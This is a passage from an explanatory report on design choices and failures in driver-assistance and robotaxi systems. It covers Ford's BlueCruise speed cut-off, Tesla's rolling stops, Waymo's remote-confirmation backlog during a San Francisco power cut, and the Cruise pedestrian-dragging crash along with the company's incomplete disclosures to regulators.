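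In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring software recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from the monitoring camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car, the software classed looking at a phone there as looking at the road. The driver was also impaired, with a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08.

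Her drunkenness and speeding make the Philadelphia crash weaker evidence against Ford's design, since no manufacturer can expect a drunk driver to supervise a car properly. The San Antonio crash is stronger evidence because police found no signs that the driver was intoxicated, and he was using the car's own navigation screen. A monitor that added up his short glances away from the road would probably have warned him again. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety, looks for a warning once a driver has looked away from the road for a total of ten seconds in any 30-second period, and requires a two-second look at the road to reset the count.

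The NTSB also cited research showing that drivers do more unrelated tasks when using such systems than when driving manually. This weakens Ford's defence of the cut-off, because the system needs an attentive driver but makes drivers less likely to pay attention.

The other part of the defence, that false braking at motorway speed can cause rear-end crashes, is more convincing. But Ford had choices besides full braking and no response. A false warning chime does much less harm than false hard braking, although frequent false chimes would teach drivers to ignore them. Ford could also have limited hands-free driving to speeds at which the cruise control still responds to stopped vehicles, and required drivers to steer for themselves above those speeds.

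The main drawback of such a limit might be lost convenience. The NTSB cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, which compared Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation. Cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The study did not include Fords, but it gives little reason to think that slower hands-free driving would cause more deaths.

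### What owners were told

The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not say that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above a certain speed. It said that the collision warning and emergency braking could detect both moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. It warned that detection of vehicles without tail lights was limited at night, but did not warn specifically of problems with stationary vehicles. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting".

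A driver could reasonably have concluded from the manual that the car would usually slow for a stopped vehicle. Ordinary use would strengthen that impression, because the cruise control responds to stationary vehicles at lower speeds and to queues that form while it is following another car.

Complaints to Ford and NHTSA suggest that many owners did not expect the limitation. The agency identified 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash, covering the Mach-E and other Ford models. It found a trend of allegations that the cruise control had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. Owners often described the lack of braking as unexpected, and said that they had to brake hard or that the emergency system activated. NHTSA did not say how many reports fitted this pattern. The cut-off applies only to stationary objects, so it cannot explain the reports about slow-moving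 vehicles.

Ford learned of the fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitored. It learned of the fatal Philadelphia crash from NTSB investigators, a month after it happened. In January 2025, almost 11 months after the San Antonio crash, the 62 mph cut-off appeared in the document that opened the second stage of NHTSA's investigation.

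### The investigations and their results

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 25 April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, on 17 January 2025. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA identified four collisions with stopped or slow-moving vehicles or other stationary objects. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other Ford models. NHTSA concluded that limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions and in several near misses.

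The true number of collisions may be higher. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, but only once they know about them. Ford submitted 35 such reports between July 2021 and December 2025, while Tesla, whose cars transmit much more crash data, submitted 2,439. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses some crashes.

NHTSA (2025) sent Ford another request for information on 18 June 2025. Ford replied on 6 August and later amended some of its answers. The investigation appears to remain open in late 2026, with no recall announced. In March 2026, Newsday reported that the Philadelphia driver was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

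The NTSB's final report, published on 31 March 2026, found that the probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-limiting feature, which allowed her to drive that fast with BlueCruise on.

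The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation on 14 April. Two of the six are for Ford:

- Its driver monitoring should detect repeated short distractions and tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.
- BlueCruise should operate only with emergency braking switched on, and should apply stricter limits on speeding. Drivers could previously switch emergency braking off while using BlueCruise, although neither driver had done so.

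The NTSB did not ask Ford to remove the cut-off. Its closest recommendation was that the Department of Transportation issue guidelines that include maximum speeds for partial automation, based on what the whole system can handle. Applied strictly, such limits would require Ford either to improve detection of stopped vehicles or to lower BlueCruise's top speed. Both recommendations to Ford concern new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road, and the NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations.

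It is also unclear whether a software update could fix the problem. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reported that, according to the NTSB, even the newest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. That conclusion is not among the 20 findings in the NTSB's final report.

### US rules on emergency braking

No federal standard required automatic emergency braking on the Mach-Es when Ford built them. In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires this system on all new light vehicles. As of the NTSB's March 2026 report, the compliance deadline for most vehicles was 1 September 2029.

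The standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, the car must brake, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow down. These requirements also apply at night. At the speeds of the two Mach-Es, a compliant car would have had to brake but could still have hit the stopped vehicle. At the 45 mph limit in Philadelphia, it would have had to stop in time.

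Braking could still make a large difference above 62 mph. The NTSB considered a car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle, the distance a car travelling at 62 mph would need to stop at 1 g. The car would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph, and the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. But the standard does not require a car at 74 mph to brake that early, so the NTSB called the likely benefit speculative.

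The standard also does not cover adaptive cruise control. Ford could meet it and keep the cut-off, as long as the emergency system did the braking. NHTSA's safety ratings do not assess cruise control performance. Euro NCAP began testing it in 2024, and its October 2025 protocol includes approaches to a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

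## Two junction rules: Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's dark traffic lights

Uber's hold and Ford's cut-off speed both affected when a car would brake for an obstacle. Developers make similar choices about traffic rules, including how strictly a car applies a rule and how certain it must be before it moves. Tesla relaxed its rule for stop signs and let some of its cars roll through junctions that looked empty. Waymo made its rule for traffic lights that had lost power more cautious, so its cars sometimes waited for a person to confirm that they could cross.

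### Tesla's seven conditions

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Tesla driver assistance system that steers, changes lanes and handles junctions while a human driver supervises. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of owners who were trying out a test version, FSD Beta. The software introduced a function that Tesla called "rolling stop", for junctions where every approach has a stop sign. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions for using it:

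1. The function was enabled in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The car had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. The car had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on its approach.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

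If all seven conditions held, the car crossed at 0.1 to 5.6 mph without first stopping; otherwise, it came to a complete stop. Tesla did not define "relevant" or "sufficient".

Tesla deliberately designed the software to treat a stop sign much like a give-way sign in these conditions. This is an imperfect example of a workaround because the cars could already make a full stop, and did so whenever a condition wasn't met.

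Tesla did not explain in the filing what it hoped to gain. Rolling at 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) saves only about 1.25 seconds, plus however long the car would have stood still. If the car brakes and accelerates at a gentle 2 m/s², stopping and regaining that speed takes 2.5 seconds, during which it covers about 3.1 metres. At a steady 5.6 mph, it would cover that distance in 1.25 seconds. Rolling also makes the ride smoother and closer to how many people drive.

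The main drawback was a smaller margin for error. At 5.6 mph a car can stop within about 0.8 metres once it brakes at 0.4 g, so the more serious danger is a hazard that it fails to detect in time. The fourth and fifth conditions depend on the car detecting nothing, so a false negative would both allow the car to roll and remove its reason to brake. The Drive similarly noted that the conditions assume the car correctly recognises its surroundings. Even if the car misses a cyclist at first, a full stop gives the sensors and the supervising driver more time to notice them.

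### The recall and the argument about human drivers

According to The Drive, Tesla's "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles came with a notice telling drivers that the car "may perform rolling stops", and several Twitter users eventually brought the matter to NHTSA's attention. The recall filing gave the full list of conditions.

NHTSA met Tesla to discuss the rolling-stop function on 10 and 19 January 2022, nearly 15 months after its release. Tesla decided on 20 January to issue a recall and filed its report a week later. The recall covered 53,822 Model S, 3, X and Y vehicles. A software update, due to reach cars from early February, disabled rolling stops. The cars could already stop fully, so Tesla didn't need to develop a new driving skill.

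According to Insurance Journal (2022), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" with the function. He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. The limit in Tesla's filing was almost three times that speed.

Tesla also reported that it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to rolling stops. This is weak evidence of safety because Tesla did not report how many rolling stops its cars had made. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Tesla would therefore need about three million rolling stops without a crash to show that the crash rate was below one in a million. If each rolling stop saves 1.25 seconds, a million of them would save only about 350 hours of driving, so even one serious injury per million would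 outweigh the time saved.

People often defend the function by saying that human drivers do the same thing. The argument has some force, since a car that behaves as people expect may be easier to drive around, and a driver who expects the car ahead to roll might rear-end one that stops. But Tesla's filing contained no evidence that rolling stops prevented such crashes. MotorBiscuit replied that rolling stops also add to the risk of collision when humans make them, so human habits are no excuse.

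Most states legally require a full stop, as The Drive noted. A manufacturer that programs rolling stops repeats a single driver's violation in every car with the setting enabled. Allowing them at empty junctions was a decision for legislators, not Tesla.

However, the recall was based on the federal law against selling vehicles with defects, not on state traffic law. NHTSA, which does not enforce stop signs, cited the federal law in its response to Musk, and its recall notice described a failure to stop as a crash risk. Tesla's filing also gave the increased risk of collision as the safety problem and did not mention state law.

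FSD still had problems at junctions after Tesla disabled the function. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta, and Fortune (2023) listed incomplete stops among the faults. Tesla acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* that some manoeuvres "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs". Tesla did not report a cause, so the filing does not show whether the incomplete stops were another design choice or an error.

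### The later investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a wider investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. "PE" stands for preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA looks into whether a potential safety defect exists, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

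The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), counted 58 reports, covering 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Eighteen complaints and one media report alleged that cars had failed to stop fully at red lights, set off before the light changed, or misread the signal. In six crash reports, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car appeared to have stopped completely before moving off on red.

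Another 22 reports alleged that cars had entered opposing lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Eleven alleged that cars had gone straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some reports alleged more than one kind of violation.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested the problem was repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix it there, but did not describe the fix. If Tesla changed only the map or settings for that junction, as Waymo did for the alley in Phoenix, the same fault could remain elsewhere. If Tesla improved how the software reads signals, the fix should help at other junctions too.

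NHTSA is focusing on whether drivers have enough warning to intervene. Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* Tesla's usual position that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to take over at all times. That argument is stronger when a car drifts slowly out of its lane than when it stops correctly at a red light and then sets off, because the correct stop gives the driver good reason to think the car has recognised the signal.

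By 3 December, the number of reports had risen 38% to 80 (62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports), although Electrek (2026) put the rise at 60%. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla to explain each crash, including how the software had classified the signals and lane markings and whether its perception conflicted with the map. It also asked Tesla to list every relevant software change, with the reason for it, and to say whether it intended to file a recall. Complete answers would help to distinguish misread signals from bad decisions based on correct readings, and could reveal any workarounds.

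Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of them to 23 February. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. After another extension in February, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to supply its tests and software changes, and only for the current version, FSD (Supervised).

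The investigation appears to be still open in late 2026, with no recall and no published finding on the cause. The 80 reports are therefore evidence of a possible defect, and NHTSA has not confirmed that FSD caused every violation. A separate FSD investigation, EA26002, moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It concerns poor visibility from glare, dust and similar conditions, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

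*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed Stephen Field, aged 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but Lambert calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", so it is unclear which of the two was in use. Nothing connects the crash to the rolling-stop function that Tesla disabled in 2022.

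### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point and that traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Videos on social media showed Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street, with no drivers to move them.

Waymo gave its explanation three days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is also the rule for human drivers in California. However, a car "may occasionally request a confirmation check". Autonomous Vehicle International reported that a human does this check, so it is a form of remote assistance.

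This extra check was a deliberate choice. Waymo said it had introduced the procedure "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and had found it effective in smaller power cuts. It did not report how many mistakes the checks had prevented. The traffic jams were a side effect of using the same procedure with many cars at once:

1. A car approached a junction, found no light on the signal and stopped as it would at a four-way stop.
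2. If the software was still unsure about crossing, the car sent a request and waited.
3. In normal conditions, someone could answer promptly and the car could cross.
4. During the power cut, many cars sent requests at about the same time, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them.
5. The unanswered requests formed a queue, and each waiting car occupied part of the road while traffic built up behind it.
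6. A car that received an answer could drive on to another dark signal and send a new request.

Waymo confirmed the spike in requests, the backlog and the delays. It did not describe each step, so the rest of this sequence is inferred from how the checks work.

### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo did not reveal how many cars sent requests, how many people answered them or how long an answer took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 cars are on the road and 20 people answer requests, taking 30 seconds for each. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute, so the system could quickly become overloaded if many of the cars sent requests at once.

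Let T be the average number of minutes that a car drives between requests. If all 600 cars are moving, they send about 600/T requests a minute. If this exceeds 40, the queue grows until only 40 × T cars are still moving, at which point requests arrive as fast as the staff can answer them. The other cars are standing still, and their number divided by 40 is the average wait in minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Cars standing still | Average wait |
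|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 15 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |

In the first two rows, the staff can keep up and each car waits only for its own answer. Cutting the driving time between requests from 20 minutes to 10 increases the number of stationary cars from 15 to 200. With 40 people answering instead of 20, the number would rise to only about 29. The calculation uses averages, so it leaves out the shorter queues that form when several requests arrive together.

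The example also shows why success in smaller power cuts was weak evidence that the system could handle a large one. A small power cut might double or triple the number of requests and still leave the staff with time to spare, but a larger one can push the system past its capacity, and then each additional request makes every car behind it wait longer.

Real traffic would complicate this further. A stationary robotaxi can trap others behind it, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Their hand signals may be harder for software to interpret than an ordinary four-way stop, which could lead to more requests.

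### What the power cut cost and what Waymo changed

Waymo reported that its cars "successfully traversed" more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which is good evidence that they could often handle such junctions. But Waymo did not say how many crossings required confirmation, how long the cars waited or how many blocked traffic. If only one crossing in 100 involved a long wait, that would have happened about 70 times.

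Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled signals, but conceded that its delayed responses had contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo's share of the delay is unknown. Fortune reported that some Waymo cars stopped where they were while others pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cited the San Francisco Standard's description of cars "blocking intersections".

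Hoodline (2025) reported that city officials sharply criticized the stalled cars. The city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home, and officials wanted the streets clear for emergency services. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in groups. It resumed service on Sunday evening. In its account, Waymo mentions coordinating with the city but no official finding about the cars.

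Philip Koopman, who had also examined the Phoenix crash, found the scale of the disruption concerning, according to Fortune. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that Waymo should be "much more forthcoming" about the jams and several other incidents. Waymo did explain the backlog within days, much sooner than the public learned of Uber's hold or Ford's cut-off. But outsiders cannot judge how badly the procedure failed without knowing the number of requests and the waiting times.

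Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update that would give its cars information about regional power cuts. It said this would let them cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's team on preparedness, and update its training for emergency workers. It did not announce more remote staff or a limit on how long a car may wait for an answer.

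Information about a power cut could reduce requests without making the cars reckless. When a car sees no light, the signal may have lost power, or the car may have failed to see a working light. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the car fails to see a working light one time in 1,000. The probability that the signal really is dark is then

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

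Asking a person makes sense at that level of doubt. If half the signals in a district have lost power, the same observation gives a probability of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 99.9%.

These numbers are also invented, and Waymo did not explain how its software uses the information. But they show how the software's confidence can increase with the same cameras. This is better than lowering the confidence required to act, because the car can stay as cautious as before on ordinary days.

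The update still depends on accurate, recent information about the outage, especially at the edge of the affected area and when power returns. A car that mistook a working red light for a dark signal could drive into crossing traffic. Sending fewer requests to remote agents would also give them fewer chances to catch such a mistake, although agents make mistakes too, as one did when a Waymo car asked about a school bus. Waymo's announcement, which Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) covered the same day, included no test results.

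### One car at a time

Tesla's rule broke the law because it directed the car through a stop sign without stopping. Waymo's more cautious rule of treating a dark signal as a four-way stop was lawful, but it caused disruption across a city, where the confirmation procedure helped to block roads. Tesla's rule caused no known crashes, but this does not show that rolling stops are safer, because Tesla's cars had drivers who could brake and nobody has published how often either procedure went wrong.

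Testing one car at a time could easily have caught Tesla's violation. A tester only needed to enable the function and approach a quiet all-way stop on a street with a low speed limit. Estimating how many crashes the violation would cause is much harder and would require a very large number of junctions. The red-light incidents in Joppa are between these two in difficulty, because a single car might reproduce the fault at that junction and behave correctly everywhere else.

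A single Waymo car could have passed the same test thousands of times by stopping at the dark signal, requesting confirmation if necessary, receiving a prompt answer and crossing. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to test many simultaneous requests with a realistic number of staff, or at least compare the expected number of requests with the number its staff could answer. Waymo later acknowledged that it was adapting the procedure to its "current scale". If the fleet doubles again and each car requests help just as often, the next large power cut will produce about twice as many requests.

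## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a collision classed as a side impact

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its lane. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). After the collision, the robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

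Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some collisions and to stay where they were after others. In the 2023 crash, the software selected the wrong response because it classed a frontal collision as a side impact. Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) released together: a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a review of Cruise's dealings with regulators by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Stanford CIS pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is "heavily redacted".

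### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light at Market Street, in the lane to the right of a Nissan with a human driver. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her to the right. Its driver later fled.

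| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer slightly right |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | Its front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
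| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Starting to rise | It moves off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Not published | A fault monitor triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the car had to request braking by the moment she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact, to avoid hitting her. It started about half a second too late. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since attentive people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. A driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had 2.9 seconds, but people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping the car would have taken at least 1.1 seconds more.

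According to Exponent, the software contributed to the first contact by failing to anticipate that the pedestrian might end up in the car's lane. The car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her, when a cautious driver might have slowed down. Exponent did not estimate how much less severe the impact would have been if the car had braked earlier. At 0.44 g, the car's average braking after the collision, each extra half-second of braking would have cut its speed by about 5 mph.

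### What the sensors registered

The car's lidar first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before impact, while she was still on the pavement. The software correctly labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her as she crossed the car's lane. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own, and did not account for where a collision might throw her.

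The software began to lose track of the pedestrian within a second of the Nissan hitting her. It last labelled her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. After that, it detected an unknown object and occupied space ahead, which was enough to start the braking.

In Tempe, relabeling Elaine Herzberg had erased her movement history and delayed the car's response to her. In San Francisco, the crucial mistake was about the pedestrian's position. The missing "pedestrian" label did not affect what the car did after the collision, because Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user.

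A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs under the car but did not classify or track them. The car also recorded physical signs that something was wrong. Its anti-lock brakes activated when the wheel ran over her, and its traction control activated two seconds into the pull-over because her body was resisting the car's movement.

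None of this led the software to detect a trapped person. The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the system into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for having one or more persistent failures. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel. Otherwise, it could have driven up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over.

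### How the car chose between staying put and pulling over

Cruise's software handled a collision in roughly five steps:

1. It registered a collision when signals from its sensors exceeded a threshold.
2. It classed the other party as either a motor vehicle or large object, or a vulnerable road user or small object.
3. It used the object's last tracked position to decide whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right.
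4. It estimated the severity of the collision from the likelihood of injury.
5. It chose a response, such as an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

Cruise redacted most of the details, so the full list of labels and responses is not public. In this collision, a "front" label would have led the car to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The "side" label led the system to rate the collision as less severe and pull the car over.

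The distinction has some logic because someone who has touched the side of a car is less likely to be underneath it than someone who was in front of it. But the software took the pedestrian's position from lidar tracking data recorded just before the impact, when she was lying on the road and mostly hidden from the sensors. The sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent outward towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

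A map error also contributed. The car first stopped in the outermost lane, where an outermost lane stop is supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and the car moved off to find another. With a correct map, the car might have stayed put even after the software classed the collision as a side impact.

Cruise deliberately designed the vehicle to pull over after certain collisions, but the side-impact label and the map label were errors. Exponent found no sensor failures or software faults that could have contributed. The software worked as Cruise had designed it to, but with a poor estimate of the pedestrian's position.

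A safer design would have allowed for that uncertainty. If driving over someone is 1,000 times as bad as staying put unnecessarily, the braking formula implies that the car should stay put whenever there is more than about a 0.1% chance that a person is under it or just in front of it. The chance is probably higher than that when a car has just hit something other than a vehicle and lost track of it.

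### What the pull-over rule was for

Cruise stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that the post-collision manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". A car that is damaged or cannot interpret its surroundings can cause a second crash or delay an ambulance if it stays in a live lane. Stalled driverless cars were already contentious in San Francisco, and Smart Cities Dive noted accusations that Cruise's vehicles had interfered with emergency vehicles.

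Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, such as another car scraping a robotaxi's door, and it gets the car closer to a minimal risk condition than stopping in traffic. Cruise did not publish how many times its cars pulled over safely after a collision, so outsiders cannot measure the benefit.

A human driver might also pull over after a scrape, but would usually have a good idea of what had happened. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before continuing. Cruise's car could have stayed still until a remote assistant had checked the cameras. Waiting would have delayed some harmless pull-overs, but collisions are rare, so it probably wouldn't have created a queue like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in the power cut.

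Cruise told California officials that remote assistance was connected when the car moved forward, but that the car made that decision by itself and received human input only after its final stop. According to notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one remote operator could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

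### The recall and what it changed

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians close to or underneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify doing so. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for another three weeks, then paused the whole fleet on 26 October.

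In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the collision software. The recall covered 950 driverless systems. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Such crashes could therefore happen fairly regularly across a growing fleet, even though they would be rare for any one car.

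Cruise responded by updating its collision detection software, and said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before resuming service.

Cruise did not explain how the update worked, so its drawbacks are hard to judge. The simplest method would be to keep the car still after more kinds of collision. This would protect anyone trapped underneath, but the car would sometimes block a lane after a harmless scrape. If Cruise instead improved the software's estimate of where the impact occurred, the car would still pull over in more of the cases where doing so is useful. The company published no figures on extra blocked lanes and did not say whether the new software could detect a person under the car. It also did not mention the map error in either recall filing,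 and it entered the cause on the official form as "NR", as Waymo did after the Phoenix pole crash.

The remedy concerned only what a car does after a collision, so a car could stay put after hitting someone and still have given pedestrians too little room beforehand. NHTSA had opened a wider investigation, PE23-018, on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Besides two reported crashes, the agency had identified two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

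### What Cruise told officials and reporters

After the crash, Cruise dealt with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued its driverless permits; the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulated its passenger service; and NHTSA, which collected its crash reports. Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole crash, including the dragging.

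| Audience | First contact or briefing | What Cruise showed or said | Did Cruise discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Night of 2 October and next day | A short video ending around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | No |
| Mayor's office | Morning of 3 October | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | 10:30 a.m., 3 October | The full video, which kept freezing or blacking out | No, but it sent the video at 1:40 p.m. |
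| DMV | 11:30 a.m., 3 October | Disputed | No, and it uploaded the full video only on 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call around 12:30 p.m., 3 October | A spoken summary; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | No, and it supplied the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m., 3 October | The full video, several times, with no connection problems | Yes, after officials asked |

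Cruise knew about the dragging before any of the briefings on 3 October. At 3:45 that morning, an engineer, Matt Wood, posted in the company's emergency channel about the car's movement after the impact, and agreed with a colleague that the pedestrian appeared to be under the car. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before the meetings with officials. Preparation notes for the NHTSA meeting describe the dragging as the "biggest issue candidly".

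Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and wait for questions, believing that it needed no explanation. But Wood's home internet connection failed repeatedly, and during the NHTSA briefing he paused the video after the impact to answer questions and did not restart it. Nobody from Cruise told the regulators what they had missed. Some of the employees who gave the briefings had never seen the full video.

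The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants who discussed this in interviews said Wood had played the full video, and a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video but that the regulators might not have been able to see its end. The firm rightly considered this dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud.

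Connection problems could not explain the omissions in Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, which had to describe the events before, during and after the crash. In the one-day report, filed about an hour after it sent the video, Cruise described the collision but left out the pull-over and the dragging. In the ten-day report, it repeated this account and stated that there were no updates. Cruise had made a paralegal responsible for these reports, who said he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first one. Cruise included the dragging in the 30-day report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

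In its written answers to the CPUC on 19 October, Cruise mentioned the pull-over but not that the pedestrian was under the car. The accompanying video did show this.

### How the public found out, and whether Cruise meant to mislead

Cruise had a fair reason to contact reporters quickly, because early news stories blamed its car and did not mention the Nissan. But its managers learned of the dragging early on 3 October and decided not to correct their public statement. Staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

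On 6 October, Forbes published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise had chosen not to answer the reporter's questions. Vogt acknowledged the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The side-impact label became public with the recall in November, and Exponent's account of the map error followed in January 2024.

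Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise's answers to the city officials and its decision to send NHTSA the full video on the same afternoon support this finding, because a company determined to hide the dragging would have had little reason to do either.

However, Quinn Emanuel also recorded second-hand accounts of employees who were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Cruise clearly withheld the dragging from reporters deliberately, even if its failure to tell regulators began as carelessness.

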